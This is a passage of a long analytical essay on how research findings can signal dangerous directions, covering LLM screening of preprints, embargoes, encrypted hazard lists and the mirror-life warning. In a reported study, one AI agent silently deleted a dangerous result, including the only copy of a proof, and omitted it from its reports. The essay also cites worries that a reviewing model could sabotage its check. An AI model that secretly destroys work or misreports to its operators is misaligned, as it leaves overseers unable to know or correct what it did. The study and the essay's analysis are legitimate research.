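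Sharma and colleagues combined keyword search with a language model, which can take account of meaning. They collected 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of listed agents, techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

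If the other keyword matches resemble those 1,000, the method would flag about 1 per cent of all the preprints, more than 25 times the rate at which the Nature group flagged its submissions. Either human editors missed many papers that should have been flagged or the model flagged far too many. It is unclear which, because Sharma and colleagues did not check the flags against expert judgements on any large scale. They also ran the screen on 500 biology preprints without the keywords and 500 random papers from other fields, and both groups scored close to zero. This confirms that the model can recognise irrelevant papers, but relevant papers near the boundary are harder to screen.

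Sharma and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the three runs agreed. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and a common rule requires at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on 8 of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. It was least consistent on the criterion about how a dangerous material could be made or obtained, where alpha was 0.33, perhaps because abstracts seldom cover this.

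Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the scores are correct, since a model can make the same mistake three times. Sharma and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second model, gpt-oss-120b. It was about as consistent as GPT-4.1, but its average score for the keyword-selected papers was 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. A journal's choice of model could therefore affect a manuscript's score more than its content does. The study also names some of its criteria inconsistently, which adds to the uncertainty. The fourth criterion is called "host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another.

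Reading only titles and abstracts can miss hazardous methods, which are usually in the full text. It works better for finding directional signals, because authors put their main claim in the abstract. However, the scoring rewarded specific and technically deep content, so a bare statement that something works would tend to score low. Sharma and colleagues also name one of the preprints they flagged and explain what triggered the flag, while stressing that the work had a legitimate purpose. Identifying a flagged preprint like this can itself create an attention hazard.

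Other tests of language models as reviewers are discouraging. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) used 51 papers on language technology and concluded that the models could not yet judge misuse risks fairly or reliably, even after steps to reduce their bias. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models on ordinary peer review and found that they failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. Newer models may do better, and GPT-4.1 was already more than a year old when Sharma and colleagues' study appeared. But an editor would most want to know how often a model's dual-use flags agree with an expert panel's, and none of these studies reports that.

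Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when real hazards are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 manuscripts are hazardous, and a screen catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9 hazardous papers and about 100 harmless ones. An editor who rejected all of them would be wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. If experts reviewed the flagged papers instead, they would have 109 to read rather than 10,000, but the final decision would then depend on the kind of expert judgement that varied so much in the iGEM study.

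AI companies already run automated screens on a much larger scale, but they screen what their models write for users, not research papers. In May 2025 Anthropic described the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on preventing extended, end-to-end help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent, released that July, had two stages. A fast classifier flagged anything about biology, and a second model then checked whether it fell into a category the company blocked.

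An independent test, described in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, divides biology questions in a similar way. A model should refuse the first set for everyone, answer the second set of 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer the third set of 144. The third set includes harmless questions close to the boundary, so that a model can't do well by refusing all biology. SecureBio has used these questions to test 52 models from 10 developers. Companies have good reasons to let their models discuss biology in general terms, because blocking this would make a model useless to students and doctors. But if a company used the same safeguards to screen manuscripts, a general claim that some approach works would probably pass.

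### Reviewing AI research before publication

One recent proposal would make screening compulsory for some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) considers how governments could enforce an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about such systems. Under one of the paper's 28 possible measures, organisations and researchers in sensitive areas would submit their results to an official body before publishing. Reviewers there would check for research that the agreement prohibits, possibly using automated classifiers to save time.

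The reviewers would look for work that advances AI. Such work may have no obvious misuse, and Scher leaves open where the line should fall. His precedents give the government much more power than a journal has. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as classified from the start, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop the publication of a patent application on national security grounds. Either law can keep back a whole document, including its conclusion, while a journal that redacts methods withholds only part of a paper.

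Scher informally ranks the measure eighth of 12 for organisations that accept monitoring, one place below the review of research plans. He ranks AI review of computer code first, but warns that people might trick the reviewing model, or that the model itself might sabotage the check. The same problems would affect classifiers that read papers. He also warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that the system could leak what it collects. An office that received every sensitive result before publication would be a valuable target for spies.

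Writers on AI systems that conduct research put less weight on checking papers. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, address the dual-use risk with limits on the capabilities a system can use, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, evaluation before deployment, and international coordination. All of these apply to the system, not its papers. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, asks for rigorous evaluation, clear accountability and a complete record of where each result came from. Such a record would let an investigator trace a hazardous finding to the system that produced it, but only after someone had recognised the hazard.

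Jimenez and colleagues also expect AI systems to produce plausible manuscripts faster than people can evaluate them. A larger volume makes automated screening more attractive, but it also means that the same false alarm rate sends more harmless papers to experts. In the example above, ten times as many manuscripts would raise that number from 100 to about 1,000, even if the number of hazardous manuscripts stayed the same.

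## Whether a screen can catch a dangerous direction

A screen for directional signals may miss a signal, or it may detect one but have no useful way of dealing with it, as with the mousepox paper. Better software can improve detection, but it can't do much about a finding that is itself the hazard.

### Facts that are not in the manuscript

The danger a signal adds depends on what hostile readers already know, who reads the paper and how much attention it gets. A screener who has only the manuscript has to guess all three.

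An AI model with access to the literature could check whether an earlier paper reported the same result. But an idea can be in print without having occurred to many people. The drug-design team had not thought of misuse until somebody asked, and no literature search would have shown how many of their colleagues hadn't thought of it either.

Readership is harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader in a million is hostile, able to use a finding and not yet aware of it. If 500 specialists read the paper, the expected number of such readers is 0.0005. If a news story takes the finding to 5 million people, the expected number is 5, which is ten thousand times higher for the same manuscript. An editor has to decide before knowing how large the audience will be, and the drug-design article showed how much that can depend on the month's news.

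A screener could instead ask how dangerous a finding would be if many people heard about it. That question is easier to answer when a manuscript arrives, but the answer would overstate the hazard of nearly every paper, because most papers get very little attention. An editor who acted on that answer would hold back a lot of work that would never have reached anyone hostile.

### Harmless papers that add up

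Several papers together can send a signal that none of them sends alone. Suppose a searcher gives an approach a 2 per cent chance of working. Four papers on separate parts of the problem then each report a finding that is three times as likely if the approach works as if it doesn't. If the findings are independent, each paper triples the odds, and the searcher's estimate rises from 2 per cent to about 6, then 16, 36 and 62 per cent. The second paper takes the estimate past the 10 per cent threshold from the earlier example, so the searcher tries the approach.

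It is hard to write a rule for single papers that handles this well. Any one of the four would raise the original estimate only to 6 per cent, so a screener who judged each paper alone would pass them all. A screener who kept track of earlier papers would stop the second, but its authors could fairly complain, because it is no more revealing than the first. Stopping it would also only postpone the problem, because the third would then take the estimate to 16 per cent. Rappert noticed that reviewers face the same difficulty.

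Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, already systematically collects and analyses open publications as part of that work. Its analysts presumably look for patterns across many papers, since a country is unlikely to publish a single paper that gives away a secret programme. A hostile searcher could do the same, and language models make it much easier to read thousands of papers.

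Journal editors see only the papers submitted to them, so they are badly placed to notice a pattern across papers. AI may spread the related results more widely. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe research plans as sequences of interdependent tasks that people and AI agents pass to one another, sometimes across institutions. Each participant might then publish one unremarkable result without seeing the others' results.

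### Why a list of dangerous directions is a hazard

A written list of dangerous directions would be the simplest way to help a screener recognise them, but it would also be a particularly bad attention hazard. Bostrom warned that defenders' conclusions about their greatest vulnerabilities are useful to an adversary, and a screening list would consist of those conclusions. In the earlier search model, a shortlist of 5 avenues out of 100 cut the average search from 50.5 trials to 3. An accurate screening list with 5 entries would do the same for anyone who obtained it. They would also have more reason to trust it than a news story, because experts would have compiled it for a serious purpose.

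A vaguer list reveals less to someone who steals it, but it also makes screening less precise. If its categories cover 50 of the 100 avenues, a thief still needs 25.5 trials on average. But if papers are spread evenly over the avenues, a screener using the vague list would flag half of them, while one using the short list would flag 5 per cent. The compilers could instead add decoys to the short list. Adding 15 harmless entries would raise the thief's average from 3 trials to 10.5, but everyone who works on those 15 subjects would face extra reviews.

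Official lists have mostly avoided this problem by being general. The seven effects in the 2012 US policy were outcomes that biologists already worried about, so publishing them revealed little. Those effects also covered the mousepox result, which the policy's list of specific agents would have missed. Even a secret list can miss dangerous directions if it is specific, because it can contain only the directions that somebody has already thought of.

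The proposal for an international halt to superintelligence would face the same difficulty. Scher leaves open which AI research to prohibit, but suggests that governments might also need to ban research that would undermine the agreement's own inspections. Inspectors would need a list of that research, and the list would show potential violators which methods the inspectors could not handle.

Encrypting a list would protect its contents, but authors would still see the decisions based on it. If a paper on one subject goes to extra review and a similar paper doesn't, they learn something about the list. An editor can make such inferences harder by giving no reasons and by also sending some randomly chosen papers to extra review, though the random reviews again take some time from researchers whose work is harmless.

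### Findings that nobody had called dangerous

A capable reader may not need a list of hazards to recognize one. Someone who understands encryption can see the danger of a fast method of factoring large numbers, even if nobody has listed it. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested how AI models behave when they have to make this kind of inference themselves.

Each model received a prompt describing it as an autonomous research agent that had discovered and verified a result. The prompt gave one main finding at the top and two or three additional findings below it, all from mathematics, biology or physics. The agent had to report its progress to an organisation, and the report was the only message it could send. The prompt never called a finding dangerous or mentioned weapons or misuse. One version simply stated that the agent had proved "polynomial factoring",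 which means that the time needed to factor a number grows slowly enough with its length for a computer to handle the large numbers that protect much of today's encrypted traffic.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of episodes, it deleted the result and did not report the finding. If both figures cover the same episodes, it kept the result but did not report it in a further 36 per cent. In one mathematics episode, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. The other three models rarely deleted the dangerous finding and always disclosed the deletion when they did.

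GPT-5.6's behaviour is hard to explain unless the model had worked out on its own that something about the main finding called for caution. The design helps narrow down what that was. Within each field, Kezin and colleagues varied the main finding and kept the additional ones fixed, so the rest of the prompt can't explain why the model treated two main findings differently. Of the eight main findings in each field, five were dual-use and three were for comparison. The comparison findings are important because a model might hide a result merely because it is astonishing. A model that hid all eight would look excellent on the five dual-use findings but be useless as a screen.

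The behaviour of the other models is harder to interpret, because a model that reports a dangerous finding may have missed the danger, or may have recognised it and judged that the organisation ought to know. Rare deletion is therefore not evidence of poor recognition. It does show that models can respond to a hazard very differently even if they understand it similarly. A company that relied on one model's discretion would have to retest it after every upgrade.

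The experiment was also easier than real screening. According to the prompt, no human could find the result in a lifetime, and the reports often leaked to the military. This gave the models two facts that a manuscript leaves out, how new the finding was and who was likely to read it. They only had to work out what the result could do, and the mention of the military was a strong hint even without any mention of weapons. A real paper may also bury its most worrying implication in a long discussion, whereas here the finding came first in a short prompt. The premise is so far-fetched that the models may have detected that they were being tested.

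A model that understands a finding well enough to withhold it can also explain to every reader why it matters, which strengthens the signal. In one report that did describe the factoring result, GPT-5.6 wrote that the result compromised the assumptions behind RSA, a widely used encryption method, and recommended treating it as a "Priority-0 result".

Silent deletion hides a finding more thoroughly than any redaction, because outsiders see neither the finding nor a gap. But the people running the agent also lose the result without knowing it, so they can't warn anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI were able to alert the US government to weak cryptography in 2026 because their researchers knew what the models had found. If one company's model had silently deleted its result, the other company would still have made the discovery, so the deletion would have gained the world little time.

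Disclosing the deletion keeps the operator informed, but if the report leaks, readers learn that the agent found something it considered too dangerous to keep. The routine findings beside the gap would also show them which field to look in.

The scenario did not let the agent tell a trusted person in private, which would have been the most sensible choice. Kezin and colleagues recall that in 1934 Szilard filed a secret patent on the chain reaction, which kept the idea out of circulation without destroying it. An agent whose only message goes through a leaky channel has no such option, so the results may be better evidence of how models behave without a good option than of how they would act with a secure way to raise a concern.

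### What a screener can do about a signal

Suppose a screener knows exactly which outputs carry a dangerous signal. The screener's options then depend on where in the output the signal lies. The three example outputs below are invented.

| Output (illustration) | What a screener can cut | What a hostile reader still learns |
|---|---|---|
| A paper with a working procedure | The procedure | That the approach works |
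| A paper that reports only that an approach works | The conclusion, which leaves no paper | Nothing, if the whole paper stays unpublished and nobody hears of it |
| A software tool that defends against one unusual attack | Some of the code | That experts think the attack is worth defending against |

Cutting helps most with the first output. It keeps the procedure from readers who need it, but does not hinder those who need only the direction.

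With the second, the screener has to accept or refuse the paper, because removing the conclusion would leave only a question and some background, which no journal would print. Softening the conclusion helps a little. If it is worded as "may be feasible", a hostile reader might raise an estimate from 2 per cent to 30 instead of 95. But 30 per cent is still far above the 10 per cent threshold in the earlier example, so this reader would make the attempt either way. Softening would also give scientists who want to build on the work a less accurate account of it.

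The defensive tool is the hardest case to screen because it may contain nothing harmful. Its name and purpose are enough to draw attention to a dangerous direction, as the Geneva Protocol reportedly drew Ishii's attention to biological weapons without describing any method. Renaming the tool might hide its purpose from a casual reader, but it would also make the tool harder to find for people who need the defence. If the screener keeps the tool private, it protects only those who already have it.

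A screen can still help when the dangerous claim is incidental to a paper's purpose, because the authors can drop the claim and keep the rest. Esvelt, for example, suggested leaving the virus's origin out of the horsepox paper. To find such cases, a screener can ask whether the paper would still be worth publishing without the worrying sentence. The H5N1 papers would not have been, because that sentence was what health officials most needed to read.

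Refusing a paper can also draw attention to it. Its authors know that a journal refused it, may guess why, and can tell other people. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Announcing that a paper was too dangerous to publish could similarly make an obscure result widely known.

### Screening a month of preprints

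Recognition also has to work at scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a large preprint server receives 42,000 submissions in a month, that 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a screen catches 80 per cent of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

About 4 of the month's papers would be hazardous, and the screen would catch about 3 of them (0.8 × 4.2 = 3.4). It would also raise about 420 false alarms, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12,500.

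Most of the correct flags might not lead to a useful cut either. Suppose the three papers the screen catches match the three outputs in the table. Reviewers can remove the procedure from one of them, but they can only release or refuse the other two. If they don't want to refuse harmless-looking work because of its topic or conclusion, the screen yields one useful cut for 420 false alarms. If each false alarm delays a paper by two weeks, the delays total 840 weeks, or about 16 years, every month.

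The screen would also miss about 10 hazardous papers a year. A single miss can be enough to release a direction, because a later flag can't make people forget a conclusion they have already read. Suppose three teams independently write papers that point the same way. If the screen's errors on those papers are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. In practice an automated screen would probably make the same mistake on similar papers, and the chance would then be closer to 20 per cent. That lowers the risk for this direction, but a screen that consistently misjudges one kind of paper would let all papers of that kind through.

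These numbers would be better if the screen covered only a few fields where hazards are more common. If 5 of the 1,000 papers in a field were hazardous (1 in 200), the same screen would catch 4 of them and raise about 10 false alarms. But somebody has to choose the fields, and if they were very narrow, making the choice public would give readers a short list of dangerous directions.

### Agents that release only papers and code

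Tomašev and colleagues use the term "AI scientist" for an agent that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out research from start to finish with minimal human supervision. Suppose such an agent can affect the outside world only through the papers and code its operator releases. A thorough check of those outputs might seem to make the agent safe.

An operator screening an agent's papers would be better placed than a journal to catch a dangerous direction. An agent with no other way to communicate can't announce its results before they are screened, as Fouchier did with his conference talk. The operator also holds everything the agent has produced, including failed attempts and unpublished drafts, and could notice when several individually harmless papers add up to a signal. That advantage shrinks if the work is spread across institutions.

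An operator can remove procedures from an agent's work before release and run the code to see what it does. Directions are harder to remove, because an agent that exists to publish research has to publish conclusions, and a filter that lets conclusions through also lets through the directional signals in them. The argument that an agent is safe because every paper and file passes a screen is therefore fairly good for data hazards but poor for idea and attention hazards. Code can also reveal a direction, for example when an operator deletes dangerous functions from a program but leaves their names in the documentation or tests.

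The value of a directional signal depends on how long it takes to test an idea. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the cost of generating raw hypotheses is approaching zero while physical testing remains costly. Suppose AI gives a searcher 1,000 ideas, one of which works, and a signal narrows them to 10, including the one that works. The average search falls from 500.5 trials to 5.5. This saves 495 months if each trial takes a month in a laboratory, but only a little over eight hours if each takes a minute on a computer. As ideas become easier to generate, there are more bad ones to rule out, which makes a signal more valuable where testing is slow but still not very valuable where testing is fast.

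An agent that produces only papers and code can't do laboratory tests, so its claims in biology or chemistry would rest on simulations and other people's data. Tomašev and colleagues caution that simulations are often crude approximations, and that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding flaws that let them score well without achieving the real aim. The agent's claims would therefore be least reliable in the fields where a reliable claim would save a searcher the most work. The AI-redesigned proteins were an example. A hostile reader might still believe such a claim, but would then often waste effort on it.

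This reassurance would no longer hold if the agent could send its designs to a robotic laboratory and report which ones worked. The papers might look almost the same to a screener, with perhaps one extra sentence about experimental confirmation, but that sentence could save a searcher years of work.

### The view that the problem is overstated

Sceptics have a good case. Ideas for causing harm are plentiful, but few people have the skill to carry them out, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has argued about biological weapons. Von Csefalvay thought attackers could learn nothing useful from the drug-design paper. There is no well-documented public case of someone causing harm because an AI paper showed that something was possible. Even discussing the problem has a downside, and Bostrom concedes that thinking about an area of risk may do more harm than good, although he would like to believe that it helps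 on balance.

Much of the sceptics' case is correct for the typical paper and the typical hostile reader. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI papers of this kind are recent and anyone who used one to do harm would have good reason to hide it. The sceptics' argument about skill is weakest in computer security, where AI agents can now supply some of the skill and a failed attempt loses the attacker almost nothing.

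The best evidence against the sceptics is that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the weak cryptographic systems as well as the methods. The companies knew what they were withholding, and a name contains no instructions. They may have had other motives, such as avoiding panic or legal trouble, but withholding the names makes most sense if they thought a capable reader could make progress from a direction alone.

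The sceptics have a stronger case about what screens should do. If only a few papers in a large collection contain a dangerous direction, and reviewers can do little about most of those they find, searching every paper for directions makes little sense. Reviewers would do more good by looking for procedures, which they can remove. They could save the harder judgement about conclusions for work where a skilled outsider could act quickly and defenders would need a long time to respond.

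## Ways to reduce the hazard other than screening the text

A screener who finds a dangerous conclusion in a finished paper can do little except refuse to publish it. Researchers and their funders have more choices. They can decide not to study a question, tell defenders the answer before anyone else, publish the answer without publicizing it, or make it harder for readers to act on.

### Reviewing the question first

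Research that isn't done produces no findings that could serve as a signal. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise scientists to judge the hazard before the work begins, and Esvelt proposes that other experts review research plans at that stage. Scientists could publish their plans for anyone to comment on, or a funder or national board could show the plans confidentially to experts from several fields who have no stake in them. Esvelt suggests confidential review for work on synthetic viruses, because some plans would be hazardous to make public.

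He has tried something like this himself. In 2014 he and his colleagues described a gene drive, a way to spread an engineered trait through a wild population. Before publishing the details, they consulted experts from various fields, who agreed that the technique would be hard to misuse because it spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten with a second gene drive. This is one case, reported by the person who favours the method, and because the experts approved, it doesn't show what a team would do if its reviewers objected.

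Early review requires scientists to disclose plans that most of them keep private so that rivals don't get there first. Esvelt thinks that sharing plans would speed up science overall, which is plausible, but the first scientists to share would risk being beaten by rivals before they saw the benefit. Reviewers also have to predict results, and Lewis and colleagues accept that in many cases nobody could have foreseen the hazard.

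An operator could review an AI research agent's questions more easily than a human researcher's, because the agent has no career to protect. The operator would check each question before assigning it, then check the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of an agent's 1,000 questions would lead to dangerous findings, and that reviewers can recognise 6 of them from the question alone. If the operator doesn't assign those 6, nobody has to decide how to redact the findings. The other 4 would reach the final check, where reviewers may find that no redaction helps.

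An agent can also drift from a harmless question to a dangerous one, so the operator would need to approve major changes of direction. The agent would also need a private way to report a surprising result, which the agents tested by Kezin and colleagues lacked. But reviewers should be more reluctant to refuse a question than to cut a paper, because a refusal keeps the answer from defenders too.

### Telling defenders first

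People who discover a dangerous finding can report it privately and keep it from the public until there is a defence. Computer security researchers do this routinely, and the teams behind the DNS and DNA-screening disclosures did much the same. An embargo only delays the signal, but by the time the signal is public, the attack is less likely to work.

Short embargoes are the easiest to justify. Suppose a hostile party has a 3 per cent chance each month of finding the same weakness independently. The chance rises to about 9 per cent over three months and 67 per cent over three years, and everyone outside the private circle remains unwarned during that time. An embargo also needs a defence that will be in place fairly soon, which the cryptography findings of 2026 lacked.

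Researchers must also decide whether to announce that an embargo exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. In July 2025 the team began a trial of publicly naming the affected product about a week after reporting the flaw, without giving technical details. It does this to alert other companies that build on the product and will have to pass the fix on to their own users.

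The team argued that this would not help attackers, but the announcement is still a directional signal. The signal is probably weak for a famous product, since attackers already assume that any large program has flaws. It would be stronger for an obscure product that few people had thought to examine.

### Managed access

Managed access lets some researchers use withheld material straight away. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that writes fake news, to help study and detect such text. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, researchers could get the larger version by emailing the team, which released it openly several months later. The 2025 protein-design scheme applies the same idea much more carefully, with a permanent custodian and an expert committee.

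These schemes don't always keep details secret. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people approved. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 10 per cent with 20 people and 92 per cent with 500.

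Directions are even harder to protect. Researchers can't apply for material unless they know it exists, so the custodian has to advertise it, and the advertisement usually reveals the direction. A direction also fits into one sentence, which somebody might accidentally disclose in a conversation or a grant application, whereas leaking a large dataset generally takes a deliberate act.

A custodian could approach suitable people one at a time instead of advertising. That keeps the direction more private, but it reaches only people the custodian already knows or can find, so someone with a good defence to offer might never hear that anyone needed it.

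### Quiet publication

Authors can also publish a finding in full without promoting it. They can skip the press release, leave out explanations of how someone might misuse the work, and avoid linking to the most dangerous earlier papers. The paper still provides evidence that the work is feasible, but that evidence is less noticeable. This takes almost no effort or money, and an author can do it without waiting for a new institution or a change in the law.

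Lewis and colleagues count this as a form of "security by obscurity", along with using jargon that mainly specialists understand. Esvelt wants authors, peer reviewers, editors and journalists to be as careful about citations as he was in his horsepox article.

People who need a paper's warning may also miss it if it is published quietly. Quiet publication conflicts with conference rules that ask authors to describe possible misuse, and with incentives from universities and funders that reward publicity. Scientists lose credit for work that goes uncited.

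Obscurity may also protect less than it used to. Searchers who use a language model to read papers don't depend on headlines, and they can use it to explain the jargon and, in some cases, the danger. It is hard to measure how often quiet publication works, because when it does, no hostile reader notices the paper.

### Lists that nobody can read

DNA suppliers need to check orders against a list of hazards, but people could use a public list to learn what to order and how to avoid detection. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which lets a supplier check an order without seeing the list or revealing the order. Esvelt, a co-author, sketched a similar system in 2018.

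The supplier's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and converts each one to a code called a hash. The same piece always produces the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. If the list contains only hashes, a computer can check for matches without holding a readable copy of either the list or the order.

Hashing alone isn't secure enough, because someone who stole the list could hash every published virus sequence and see which ones appeared on it. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into every hash. Separate computers called keyservers hold the key and limit how many hashes anyone can request, which makes it impractical to test huge numbers of guesses.

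The supplier also has to hide the order from the keyservers. In a toy version, a piece of DNA corresponds to 5, and the supplier secretly picks 3 to disguise it. The supplier raises 5 to the power of 3 and sends 125 to the keyserver. The keyserver's secret key is 2, so it squares 125 and sends back 15,625. The supplier takes the cube root and gets 25, which is 5 squared. That is the hash made with the key, and the keyserver never received the 5. Anyone could guess secrets this small, but the real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which guessing is infeasible. It also splits the key among several servers. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can produce a hash together, but a thief who broke into two would learn nothing about the key.

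Scientists can add a hazard to the list without the operators, and potentially other contributors, learning what it is. Baum and colleagues say they want to avoid making emerging threats "credible" by putting them on a public list, so part of the design defends against attention hazards.

A test of the system used more than 67 million letters of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The system would have refused about 0.4 per cent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. Exact matching causes few accidental alarms because there are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible sequences of 30 letters.

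SecureDNA makes a dangerous idea harder to carry out without hiding it, so it can help even after a signal has spread, but only if suppliers use it. Esvelt estimated in 2018 that about 20 per cent of the market did no screening, and that governments could make screened DNA much cheaper than unscreened DNA for about 500 million dollars a year. The United States alone was spending about 7 billion dollars on biodefence.

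Exact matching doesn't work for ideas, because changing even one letter of a text changes its hash completely, and two papers can reach the same conclusion without sharing a sentence. An AI model could instead convert each claim into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, with similar claims getting similar numbers. Cryptographers can already compare encrypted numbers, so a screen could in principle look for papers with claims close to an entry on a secret list. Somebody would have to decide how similar two claims must be to count as a match, which would bring back the false alarms.

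There are also far fewer broad ideas than DNA sequences. The earlier search model had only 100 avenues, so someone who could test claims against the list could discover every entry with at most 100 queries. Sending the answers only to a trusted reviewer would make this harder. A list that nobody can read is also hard to correct, because an author could not contest a mistaken entry without knowing what it was.

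### The public warning about mirror life

Publicity may sometimes be safer than silence. Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not stop such bacteria. The scientists argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe, and thought the capability was probably at least a decade away. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the warning was rare because some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology.

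Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, recounts how the danger of mirror life went unexamined for decades. Chemists mentioned it briefly in 1992. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they recommended work towards mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, recalls that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was present. The meeting was a chance to review the idea before most of the work began, but it had the wrong mix of experts.

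Esvelt began looking into the risk at about the same time. In February 2022 he described it to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted specialists he knew, and none could reassure him. The group added members privately, asked experts to disprove its argument, and briefed the White House, the NSA, the British and Singaporean governments and the United Nations. It published nearly three years after Esvelt's conversation with Relman.

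The authors knew that publishing would draw attention to a destructive idea. The technical report they released with the article gives two reasons for accepting this. First, well-meaning scientists were on course to create mirror bacteria eventually, and they could not avoid the danger without knowing about it. Second, anyone with hostile intent would have needed an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to succeed within a decade, so an early warning gave them very little they could use. James Smith, who helped coordinate the group, told 80,000 Hours that he found the first reason the most compelling, because a later warning would have left less time to respond.

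A warning of this kind can make the idea both more attractive and harder to carry out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile group in the distant future would think the idea 20 per cent likely to be sound, and would have a 30 per cent chance of carrying it out with methods that other scientists had published. The group would put its chance of success at 6 per cent. A warning might raise its confidence in the idea to 80 per cent. If scientists responded by not developing the methods, the group's chance of carrying out the idea might fall to 2 per cent, and its estimate of success to 1.6 per cent. If scientists ignored the warning, that estimate would rise to 24 per cent.

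Many scientists and funders have responded to the possible risks of mirror life. In February 2025 nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create it if the risks are as bad as they seem. A UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. The WHO published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* in February 2026, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief in March. United Nations University has published their advice to set policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. In July the science journalist Tom Ireland reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that no research group was known to be trying to create it. Mirror life was still hypothetical in November, when RAND published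 *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026).

Scientists changed their own plans, which is more telling than the absence of mirror bacteria in 2026, since almost nobody expected any so soon. Kate Adamala shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology and then became the first author of the warning. According to Smith, everyone who had previously said they wanted to make mirror life now opposes it. But most official responses are recommendations, and Ornes reports that it is still unclear who would enforce any limits.

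Some scientists think the warning went too far. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he and others argue that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington ranks the danger at "about position 382 on my list". If they are right, the publicity may have hindered useful medical research while improving safety little.

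The warning also reached people its authors would rather not have told. Smith is now most concerned about malicious actors who might want to make mirror life in the long term. Policymakers still have to decide which earlier steps to restrict, and publishing a precise list of those steps would itself be an attention hazard.

### AI organisations that hold back research

Some AI organisations have held back whole lines of research. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its leaders feared that some results could speed up the development of powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. They also wanted researchers to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. MIRI is a non-profit with no AI product to protect, so a commercial motive is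 unlikely.

Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, published its own policy in July 2022. It classed projects as secret, private or public, and restricted secret ones to named individuals. The stated aim was to avoid speeding up AI capabilities. Connor Leahy, one of the company's founders, had copied GPT-2 as a student and then decided not to release his copy. That history makes the safety motive believable, but a company also benefits from keeping its methods from competitors.

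Competition seems to have been the main motive for Google DeepMind's limits on publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made publication harder and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A fixed delay on commercially valuable papers mainly protects a company's lead, since an embargo meant for safety would normally last until defenders were ready. The company had also reportedly blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than rivals, though the public may need to know about such results.

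Withholding a finding for either reason keeps it from hostile readers, and a blanket policy reveals less than withholding a single paper. But secrecy prevents other researchers from finding mistakes. In 2020 MIRI acknowledged that its main private research had made less progress than it had hoped. Outsiders had little chance to help with that work, and they still can't judge whether keeping it private prevented any harm.

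### When disclosure helps defenders more

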